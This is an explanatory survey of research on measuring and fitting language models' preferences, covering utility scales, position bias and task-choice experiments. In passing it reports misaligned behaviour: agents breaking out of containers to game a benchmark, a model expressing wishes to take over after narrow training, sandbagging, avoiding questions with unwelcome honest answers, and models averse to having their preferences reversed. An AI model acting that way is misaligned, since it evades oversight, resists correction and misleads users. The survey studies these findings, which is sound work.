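# Measuring and predicting AI models' preferences, for deployment and for detecting misalignment

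## What does it mean to say that an AI model has a preference?

In AI research, a model's preference is a stable disposition to choose one option over another. Researchers take their vocabulary from economics and psychology. They measure preferences by repeatedly offering a model pairs of options and recording which it picks. The options may be tasks, questions to answer, or imagined states of the world. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it has appeared only as preprints.

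In one such experiment, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, showed 20 language models two questions at a time. Each model had to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then answer that question. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The rest were synthetic. To create them, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, which produced mostly contemplative prose, and then wrote questions that called for similar prose. Nearly every model favoured these synthetic questions over every kind of human question, and all 20 disfavoured requests for product recommendations and for ethical judgements. The fitted scores imply that a model would typically choose its most favoured kind of question over its least favoured kind about 97% of the time.

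### How a model comes to favour some tasks

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network until it can predict, piece by piece, how a vast body of books, news, code and forum threads continues. Continuing a novel or a forum argument requires some working model of the people in it, so the network learns to write in the voice of many characters, which researchers call personas. In post-training, the developers give the network dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training selects and refines one of the personas learned in pretraining, and that users mostly interact with this Assistant.

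Developers can write down the character they want, as Anthropic does for its Claude models in a document it calls Claude's constitution. But they train the network on particular texts and replies, and it generalises from them in ways that nobody chose. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple coding requests, and the model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. Models did not show this wider change when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that unrequested security holes are evidence about the sort of character who would write them, and that training moves the Assistant towards that character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect, in which the Assistant can pick up the traits of human characters after training only on third-person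 stories about them.

The dislike of dull work is a milder case. Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. At equal output lengths, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious (alphabetical sorting, converting temperatures) than when it was creative (metaphors, crossword clues). Developers have no commercial reason to want this preference. But the researchers had no access to versions of the models from before post-training, so they cannot say at which stage it arose.

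### What the word covers

A preference is a disposition, which includes what a model would do in situations that may never arise, so a single choice is weak evidence of one. To show a preference, the model has to make the same choice when someone repeats the question, rewords it or swaps the order of the options.

A model's preferences are distinct from its capabilities. A factual question has a right answer, so answering it correctly shows capability. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in the preprint *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a trade-off between an investment's risk and return has no right answer in the abstract, because only the chooser's preference can settle it. A model can reason well and still choose so erratically that it shows no stable preference.

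A propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a given way in a given kind of situation. The term is broader than "preference" because it includes habits, such as writing long answers, that a model can show even when it isn't offered alternatives. An abstract value such as honesty is more general still, and does not determine particular choices. For example, all 20 of Wang and colleagues' models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model could have that preference and still endorse honesty whenever anyone asked about it, and answer truthfully whenever it did answer. The behavioural definition of preference also leaves out feelings. Saying that a model prefers metaphors to sorting means that it will pick metaphors, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

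Papers on training chatbots from human feedback use "preferences" to mean those of the human judges, not the chatbot's. In post-training, developers often show people two replies to one request and ask which is better. They can then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these verdicts, and adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against conflating a reward model with a chatbot's own values. The judges' verdicts help to cause the chatbot's dispositions but are not a record of them, and the two seem to differ in the case of dull work.

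### Rankings and numbers

Decision theory supplies the notation. Write x ≻ y when the chooser prefers x to y, and x ∼ y when it is indifferent between them. Two conditions make a set of preferences coherent:

- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≻ y, or y ≻ x, or x ∼ y.
- Transitivity: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. Indifference must carry over in the same way.

When both hold over a finite set of options, there is a utility function U that gives every option a number such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. To construct it, let U(x) be the number of options that x beats. If x ≻ y, then by transitivity x beats everything that y beats, and it also beats y, so U(x) exceeds U(y) by at least one. If x ∼ y, they beat the same options, so their numbers are equal. If the preferences form a cycle, such as x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x, no utility function exists, because the numbers would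 have to satisfy U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x).

Cycles can also cost money. Suppose a model acting for an investor has those three preferences and holds z. A trader can charge it a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z, leaving the investor with the original asset and less money. Completeness can also fail, for instance when a model declines to choose. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the labels offered. This is a weak test, since a model that picked A or B at random would pass it.

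The numbers so far show only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 10, 1,000. Real models can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Researchers therefore measure how often a model chooses one option over another, and give each option a utility score so that the differences between scores reproduce those frequencies. They can test the fit on held-out data, meaning choices they didn't use to fit the scores. Coherence is then a matter of degree, measured by how closely a set of choices fits a single ranking without cycles.

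### Saying and doing

Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, including one in which the model receives a pet parrot. The answer is a stated preference because it has no consequences. A revealed preference is what a model picks when it must then carry out its choice or bear the result. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy, without reference to the satisfaction they get from it. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first, and a consistent shopper will not buy the second when the first is also affordable.

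Both kinds of study use forced-choice questions, which offer the model two options and require it to pick one. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a format taken from Wang and colleagues, in which the prompt begins "Pick one task to complete" and the model must give a letter and then do the task. Researchers use the term "revealed preference" inconsistently. Buchanan and Foster apply it to a bare one-letter answer about hypothetical portfolios, though by the stricter definition that answer is a stated preference. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about an earlier study that told models they controlled a runaway trolley, because the models had no reason to think the choice was real.

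An instrument is a question format or procedure for eliciting a preference. It is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what researchers say it measures. A model with an extreme position bias picks the option in a certain place, whatever that option contains. As long as nobody swaps the options, the result will be perfectly reliable, but it won't measure the model's preference between tasks. Other threats to validity are harder to remove. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid real estate tasks, but those tasks differ from others in more than their industry, and the researchers concede that some feature correlated with the industry label may drive the choice.

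Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may also change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues think this threatens their results less than it threatens most safety tests, because the model must do the work it chooses and because few of the pairs have an obvious "right" option. Their argument is persuasive for a choice between sorting words and writing metaphors, but less so for obscene or harmful questions, where a model could easily guess which choice a tester would approve of.

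### The dispute over the word

Mazeika and colleagues hold that current models have value systems in a meaningful sense, not just haphazard opinions picked up from training text. Their evidence is that thousands of a model's separate answers fit one ranking, and fit it more closely in larger models. There would be little reason to expect this if the opinions were haphazard. The evidence is not conclusive, however. The people who wrote the training text share a rough ranking of outcomes, so a model that faithfully imitated them might also give orderly answers. A model's answers to hypothetical questions can also be orderly without guiding what it does.

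How much the order proves depends partly on one's theory of desire. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. An interpretationist could accept coherent, predictive choices as sufficient evidence. A representationalist would also want to find an internal state that plays the role of a desire. To look for one, researchers can train a probe, a simple and usually linear model that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers several theories of mind and concludes that many of them would allow for desires in language agents, which are systems built around a language model that reason and plan in words.

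On another view, preferences belong to the persona, not the network. Marks and colleagues compare the Assistant to a character in a story. It makes sense to discuss the character's goals, but ascribing goals to the network may be a mistake, like confusing a novelist with a villain. In a 2026 preprint, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues prompted a single network to play an evil character and found that its ranking of tasks had a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's. If this view is right, a measured preference describes a model in a particular role, and a prompt that changes the role may change the preference. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network also has aims of its own. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and doubts that anything with mental states lasts through a conversation, because he sees too little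 connection between one step of the computation and the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network's attention mechanism carries forward much richer information than the transcript alone could.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, denies that AI models have preferences. His essay *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) calls AIs "sequence completion engines" that "do not have innate preferences or underlying motivations". He mainly argues that the case for Claude having an inner self is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that discusses its possible moral status and says that it may develop preferences, Claude then produces language to match, and the developers, he says, take that language as a sign of an inner self. He also argues that language models lack the drive to stay alive and keep their bodies stable, and that preferences are generally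 thought to arise from such drives.

The behavioural definition answers part of this. It doesn't require a preference to be innate or to have a motive, so a disposition that comes entirely from training still counts, just as a taste acquired at school is still a taste. The model doesn't need a body either, provided its choices are stable. The charge of circularity is strongest against what a model says about its own nature. It is weaker against the aversion to tedious sorting that Wang and colleagues found in models from different developers, since no developer has an obvious reason to teach it. Suleyman himself warns of OpenAI agents that were told to score well on a benchmark and broke out of their containers to find out more about how to succeed at it. Predicting such behaviour requires some account of what a system tends to choose, whether or not we call it a preference.

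But much of his case still holds under this definition. A model's apparent dislike of drudgery may only repeat what many people have written about drudgery, and a table of its choices can't show whether it is repeating them or has a motive of its own. Whether a given model's choices are stable enough to count as preferences has to be tested, and for some models and some instruments they may not be. The definition also doesn't address his practical worry that a system trained to think of itself as having preferences and rights will be harder to control.

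### Why measure preferences

A model's preferences affect the service its users get. Wang and colleagues note that a model may steer a conversation towards tasks it favours or put less work into others. People who delegate decisions to a model also cannot spell out every trade-off in advance. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so different models would choose materially different portfolios from the same menu of assets.

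Safety researchers are also interested in preferences as possible signs of misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the danger from a capable system depends increasingly on what it is inclined to do. Measuring preferences might reveal unintended goals before a model acts on them. It might also suggest why a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a task or test. Wang and colleagues, however, describe most of the preferences they found as neither aligned nor misaligned.

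The remaining reason is the possible welfare of the models themselves. In *Exploring model welfare*, Anthropic lists the potential importance of model preferences among its research questions and says it is deeply uncertain about the subject. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual environment, found reliable correlations, and treats preference satisfaction as a candidate measure of welfare. Any such measure needs more than a list of choices. Beckmann and Butlin report an argument that an entity without some baseline coherence in its desires or values has no coherent interests, so it seems that nobody could benefit or harm it.

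## How are a model's answers turned into a scale of preferences?

Researchers turn a model's choices into utility scores much as chess federations turn game results into ratings. Mazeika and colleagues described the procedure in detail in a February 2025 preprint and presented a revised version at NeurIPS later that year.

### Collecting the choices

The researcher starts by writing the options. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. How attractive an outcome is depends on what the model already believes. A model that thought cancer had been cured would have little reason to choose news of a cure, so the researchers concede that scores from different models are not perfectly comparable.

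The researchers then showed the model two of the outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which of the implied states of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. The replies are stated preferences. The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it samples its words from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so a slight preference would look like an overwhelming one. Mazeika and colleagues used the default of 1.0. If a model's true rate of choosing x over y is 80%, the rate observed in twenty answers will typically be off by about nine percentage points. The researchers found that extra samples barely changed the final scores, probably because each score is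 based on dozens of pairs.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. Asking about all of them would be expensive, so the researchers used 8,965, or about 7%. Their program first paired each outcome with two others at random and fitted provisional scores. It then added pairs in batches of 500, favouring outcomes with close scores and few comparisons so far. Close pairs are the most informative, just as a chess player's rating gains little precision from games against beginners. The researchers held out other randomly drawn pairs for the final test.

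### Fitting the numbers

Researchers then fit a random utility model, which treats the utility of an option as varying from one trial to the next. Mazeika and colleagues chose a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each option x a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On each trial, the chooser in effect draws a value for both options and picks the higher. The probability of picking x over y is then

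P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as μ(x) rises above μ(y). A large variance brings the probability back towards 50%, so the formula can describe an option about which the model is erratic whatever the alternative. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed frequencies. The mean serves as the option's utility score.

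The Bradley–Terry model is simpler and gives each option a single score s:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

The score of x minus the score of y therefore equals the log-odds of choosing x over y, which is the natural logarithm of P(x ≻ y) / P(y ≻ x).

Elo ratings, which chess made familiar, use the same curve with different units. In the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of 10 to 1:

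P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R(x) − R(y))/400)

The two formulas agree when R = s × 400/ln 10, so one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale is about 174 Elo points.

Suppose a model picks A over B in 80 of 100 trials and B over C in 70 of 100, with the order of the options balanced. The log-odds are ln(80/20) = 1.386 for A over B and ln(70/30) = 0.847 for B over C. If C has a score of 0, B has 0.847 and A has 2.23. The model should therefore pick A over C with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2.23), or about 90%. In Elo points, A is 241 above B and 388 above C. A Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts 91%, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

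The comparison of A with C tests the scale because it wasn't used to fit it. If the model picks A about 90 times in 100, one scale describes all three options. If it picks A only 60 times, the scale ranks the options correctly but misstates the distances between them.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged. The scores therefore don't show whether a model would rather have none of the options. To find out, a researcher can add a reference option, such as doing nothing, and measure the other options' scores from it.

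### What a cycle does to the fit

Now suppose that the model picks C over A in 60 of 100 trials. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. The differences between scores must add up to zero around any such loop:

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0

But the observed log-odds add up to 2.64 (1.386 + 0.847 + 0.405), so no set of scores can match them. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives B and C the same score and A a score 0.405 higher.

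| Choice | Observed | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| A over C | 40% | 60% |

Each prediction is wrong by 20 points, and the fit predicts the wrong preference between A and C. A few cycles among hundreds of options would hardly matter, but if cycles are common, the scores will predict held-out choices badly.

### Coherence in the models of 2024

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones in their main text, though an appendix lists 28 open-weight models. Developers released all of these models by the end of 2024 and have since replaced most of them, so the findings about particular models are now mainly of historical interest.

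For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the proprietary models, an average of 90.3% of the answers to each pair went to whichever option it favoured. Its fitted scores picked out the favourite in 92.0% of the held-out pairs. For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on a program that answered A or B at random. Its fitted scores picked out the favourite in 50.3% of the held-out pairs. An average of 58.7% of its answers went to the option it chose more often, which is above 50% because 20 random answers seldom split ten to ten.

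The researchers also drew sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. They write that this probability fell below 1% for the largest models. But the conference version gives the logarithm of GPT-4o's cycle probability as −1.61, or a probability of about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base ten, as in the accompanying plot. Also assuming base ten, the random program's probability is 33%.

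Coherence rose with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by a model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, rather than by its size. Across models, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on held-out pairs and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle probability. Part of this relationship may come from the use of lettered options in both tests, because a weak model that struggles to connect the letter B with the text beside it will do badly on MMLU and also give inconsistent answers to preference questions.

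The study's test of expected utility is more demanding, because it concerns the distances between scores as well as their order. Let L be a lottery that yields each outcome o with probability p(o). A chooser has the expected utility property if

U(L) = Σ p(o) U(o)

If receiving $100 has a utility of 1 and receiving nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5. The researchers offered models lotteries alongside ordinary outcomes, fitted a score to each lottery from the model's choices, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. The average gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. A model could pass this test by calculating the average from the probabilities in the prompt. The researchers therefore also used outcomes with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency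 in 2028, whose score should match the weighted average of the scores for the possible winners. The gap was again smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.68.

They then looked for signs that models value some states as means to others. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. The more capable models tended to score working hard in line with its likely outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, such as by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion. In another test, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility score more than 60% of the time. This links the scores to freer answers, although the model still only had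 to name a painting.

Other findings concerned the content of the scores:

- The more capable two models were, the more alike their scores tended to be. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data is responsible.
- On 150 proposals for US policy, most models clustered together, which the researchers describe as consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.
- When the choice was between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the more capable models discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. They discounted steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.
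- More capable models gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, but they were also more averse to future reversals of their strongest preferences.

The researchers also trained probes to predict the scores from some models' internal activations. Further training can change the scores. To show this, they used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the assembly's votes. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions not used in training.

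### Exchange rates

The study drew most attention to its exchange rates, which express how much of one good a model would give up for another. To derive them, Mazeika and colleagues wrote options in the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a particular country, and varied N. They fitted a utility score to each option as before. They then fitted a curve to the scores for each good:

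U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The logarithm means that going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. To find how many units of good i are worth N_j units of good j, one sets the utilities equal and solves for N_i:

N_i = exp( (a_j ln(N_j) + b_j − b_i) / a_i )

The researchers left out goods whose scores did not lie close to a curve of this shape.

GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. In choices about a person's years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such ranking if asked directly. They cite this as a reason to prefer the indirect method, which can expose values that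 a model has learned not to state.

These ratios can be extreme even when the model's choices show only a slight preference. In an invented example, the curves for two goods both have a slope a of 0.2, and their intercepts b differ by 0.46. The exchange rate is exp(0.46 / 0.2), or about 10 to 1. But if each option has a variance of 1, the Thurstonian formula implies that the model picks one unit of the favoured good over one unit of the other only 63% of the time. The exchange-rate formula divides by the slope and then takes an exponential, so a slight preference produces a very large ratio when the model is not very sensitive to quantity. A model whose choices barely depended on the number of lives, and slightly favoured one country, would appear to value people there many times more than people elsewhere.

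The rates are still informative, since each curve draws on many comparisons and a consistent preference for some nationalities over others is a finding in itself. But the evidence for the direction of that preference is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The rates can also shift with the context of the question.

### Position bias

All these scores depend on how researchers deal with position bias. Suppose a model always answers "A", and researchers ask it to choose between x and y ten times in each order. It chooses x all ten times when x comes first and never when x comes second. Averaged over the two orders, x is chosen 10 times out of 20, the same result as for a model that is indifferent between x and y.

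Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that a model that picks the same letter in both orders is indifferent between the options and has no other way to express this. In their example, GPT-4o chose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and when they cut it to $1,000 it took the car in both, so the bias appeared only when the options were close in value. When GPT-4o had no firm preference it generally answered "A", whereas Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging the two orders gave much better predictions on held-out pairs for a wide range of models. The researchers conclude that the underlying preferences are intact.

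The example shows that GPT-4o had preferences about money and cars, unlike a model that always said "A". The conclusion about neutrality is less certain, because a model that slightly preferred the car would give the same pattern of answers if it also had a tendency to choose A that was strong enough to hide that preference. Averaging would improve the fit in that case too, because it cancels a tendency to choose one position, whatever the cause.

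The two explanations have different consequences for the scores. Suppose a model's preference for x over y has log-odds of 0.5, so that it would pick x 62% of the time if position had no effect. Suppose also that position bias adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The model now picks x 92% of the time when x is first and 18% when it is second, for an average of 55%. The average still shows that the model prefers x, but makes the preference look weaker. This can leave rankings intact but may distort the distances between scores and any exchange rates that depend on them. A researcher could avoid some of the distortion by adding a term for position to the formula and estimating it along with the scores.

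Researchers can test for indifference more directly by giving the model a neutral option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) did this and reports that the high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate. The paper's objection goes beyond position bias. Because a forced choice has to produce a winner or a tie, it can turn a consistent refusal to rank human lives into a table of slight apparent preferences, which the exchange-rate formula then magnifies. However, a model that has learned to call all lives equal might choose the neutral answer and still favour some people in practice. The two formats measure different things, and neither alone can establish how a model would act.

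Position bias persists in models released after 2024, though Mazeika and colleagues found that it became rarer as models grew more capable. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four recent models which of two qualities a future update should improve, covering every pair from a list of 32 in both orders. Among the pairs with a clear answer, swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5.

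This is a single-author preprint from a research sprint, and its design would tend to bring out position bias, because all 32 qualities are desirable, which makes many pairs close, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The models answered each order of a pair only once per version of the question, so chance may explain some of the reversals. A clear ranking still emerged, with honesty winning 84.3% of its comparisons on average across the four models and pride winning 9.7%. Yazan counted a pair as a tie when the two orders gave different answers, which pulls every score towards 50% and widens the margins of error but does not favour any particular quality. Publishing the rate of reversals, as Yazan does, lets readers see how much position alone contributes to apparent ties.

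### What a good fit can show

The fit on held-out pairs could not have reached 92% if GPT-4o had answered at random or always picked the same letter.

The accuracy figure depends partly on the list of outcomes. If the list includes both a coffee mug and an asteroid impact, held-out pairs drawn at random will mostly be easy, and any chooser with common sense would answer them consistently. A list of 500 similar outcomes would be a harder test. Mazeika and colleagues also scored accuracy by whether the fit predicted the majority choice, so a predicted probability of 90% counts as correct even if the model picked that option only 60% of the time. High accuracy therefore supports the ranking but not the distances between scores. The expected utility test gives some evidence about distances, though even the more capable models still showed gaps, if smaller ones.

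Some values fit poorly on any such scale. If a model absolutely refuses to do something, a utility function can represent the refusal only with infinite values, as the researchers acknowledge. A fitted score is finite, so it would represent the refusal as a very strong dislike that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

A good fit also doesn't show whose preferences the scores describe. Mazeika and colleagues used the procedure on a language model playing American politicians. The scores of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The method evidently works on a role, so a good fit cannot settle whether the preferences belong to the network or to the Assistant persona.

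Consistency also differs from accuracy. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), a preprint about a different task, makes this point about models that estimate how much a person would value particular flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms in dollars. If the person's preferences fit a single set of dollar values, but no such set can reproduce the model's average answers to every type of question, then the estimates from at least one type of question must be wrong. But a model can also be consistently wrong about the person. Similarly, a model's consistent answers about imagined outcomes can be poor predictors of what it does.

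## What do models choose when the choice has consequences?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. Cheap talk can be true, but a listener needs some other reason to believe it. A model's stated preferences are cheap talk, since nothing follows from them. Training can also shape these answers directly. When Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung sought models to answer a wellbeing questionnaire for *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, most of the commercial models they tried declined up to 80–100% of the time. They attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. They point out that a denial is no evidence about the model if a developer has rewarded it, and neither is a trained claim to be suffering.

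Researchers have tried to address this problem by making models do the tasks they pick, by making them weigh points in a game against a threatened penalty, and by inferring what they value from their decisions under uncertainty.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model has to do the task it chooses. Their test of dull work used three tedious tasks, such as sorting words, and three creative ones, such as inventing joke expansions of acronyms. Each time, the model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. It might have to choose between converting 5 temperatures and converting 10, or between 80 and 160. Each model made 150 choices for each task.

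The raw choices are hard to compare, because a metaphor takes more words than a temperature. The researchers therefore measured length in tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write, and fitted a curve for each model and task:

P(chooses shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and T is the average number of tokens in a completed shorter version. They averaged each curve over the same range of lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones.

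In an invented example, a model's curve for tedious tasks has a = −3 and b = 0.5. The model picks the shorter version 50% of the time at 64 tokens and 73% of the time at 256, with an average of 62% over that range. Its curve for creative tasks has the same a but b = 0.3, which gives an average of 29%. The gap between the averages is 33 percentage points, and it would be zero if the model's choices depended only on length.

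The gap grew with capability, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that never do, which is not statistically significant in such a small group. The more capable reasoning models avoided long tedious tasks but chose longer creative ones, so a general habit of saving tokens can't explain the result.

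The second experiment used 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and the 20 synthetic questions based on models' free writing, which the researchers call "leisure" questions. A language model turned an essay on fungi, for example, into a casual question about what makes fungi so special. The models strongly preferred the leisure questions, but this may be partly because a language model wrote them. Although the researchers asked for casual grammar and erratic capitals to imitate Quora, a model might still favour text that resembles its own. The ranking of the nine Quora categories, with concept explanations and troubleshooting at the top, doesn't have this problem because people wrote all of those questions.

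To find out which features of a question mattered, the researchers had the models label 514 questions on 15 features, then estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant. The percentages below are the pooled effects, expressed as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise similar question without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo points) | Chance that a model picks it |
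|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". They suggest that the tendency that led earlier chatbots to flatter users openly now leads models to avoid questions with unwelcome answers. The measurement doesn't establish that cause. The 15 features didn't include the question's category, so some of the aversion may be to requests for relationship advice or moral verdicts, which often have unwelcome answers. The labels are also partly subjective. The 20 models agreed only moderately about which honest answers would be unwelcome (0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the analysis used each model's own labels, so it does show that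 models tend to avoid questions whose honest answers they themselves label as unwelcome. It doesn't show that they would refuse or evade such a question if they had no alternative.

The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. The models favoured tasks from professional, scientific and technical services and disfavoured those from retail, finance and real estate.

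Models from different developers ranked the options in similar ways. For a typical pair of models, the rank correlation was 0.79 across the ten categories of question and 0.53 across the nine sectors of work. The correlations were lower for individual questions (0.63) and individual tasks (0.46). The models differed more when the researchers gave them free time, a computer terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures such as fractals, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

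More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences. On the Quora questions, the correlation between the capability index and the logarithm of the cycle probability was −0.67. Position bias complicates this result. Llama 3.3 70B, the most extreme case, favoured the first of two GDPval tasks by odds of 257 to 1. The researchers estimated position bias as a separate term in the Bradley–Terry formula, so it doesn't affect the Elo scores, but they counted cycles in the raw choices, which still contain the bias. When they removed models with a bias of 200 Elo points or more, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. For GDPval tasks it was only −0.25 among 13 models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

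Wang and colleagues regard the unfiltered results as more representative because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a user can rely on a model's choices, but less so for judging whether more capable models have more consistent preferences between tasks, since a strong position bias would hide that consistency. There is better evidence that preferences become stronger with capability, because the researchers corrected their measure of strength for position. Its correlation with capability was 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for tasks.

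### Is the work a stake for the model?

A procedure is incentive-compatible if participants do best by choosing what they actually prefer. In an economics experiment on risk, for example, the researcher may play out one of the gambles a participant chose and pay the winnings, so someone who picks a gamble they don't want may have to accept its outcome. Wang and colleagues argue that their design follows the same logic, but with the task as the consequence instead of money.

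Incentive compatibility requires only that the chooser prefers one outcome to the other and that its choice settles which one it gets. The choice can therefore meet this standard even if the work is no burden to the model, which is an obvious objection to these tests. A person who picks 160 temperature conversions gives up an hour and gets tired, while a model in these tests carries no fatigue or memory from one trial to the next, and the researchers pay for the computing. But under the behavioural definition of preference, a model disposed towards metaphors still gets what it prefers by picking metaphors.

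It is harder to know whether having to do the work afterwards influences the choice. The model may choose A or B as it would in a hypothetical question, based on a general picture of what an assistant would like, and then complete the task. All three experiments require the work, so they cannot show whether the requirement changes what models pick. Researchers could test this by offering the same models the same pairs with and without the requirement.

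The stake was also smaller in the GDPval experiment, because the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens to save money and no model did a full job. They point out that the models didn't know about the limit when they chose. The limit therefore couldn't have affected their choices, but the experiment relied on the models believing they would do the full job.

The better argument for this design is that it resembles ordinary use. An agent with a list of jobs has to pick one and start on it, and its choice affects the user regardless of what caused it. Anthropic reports similar tests of its Claude models, covering task qualities such as difficulty and urgency.

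### Points against threats

Biologists measure how much an animal wants something by testing what it will endure to get it, such as how extreme a temperature it will tolerate to reach tastier food. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to a text game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The researchers tell it to maximise its points, but also that choosing 3 will bring a momentary feeling of pain, ranked on a scale up to 10. In other versions, they describe the pain in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", or say that choosing 2 will bring pleasure.

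The researchers ran each version 50 times on nine models. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 every time. A model makes a trade-off if it usually takes the three points when the pain is mild and usually gives them up when the pain is severe. To locate the switch, the researchers fitted a curve to the choices:

P(chooses 3) = σ(β₀ + β₁r)

where r is the level of pain. The probability is 50% when r = −β₀/β₁, which is the switching point.

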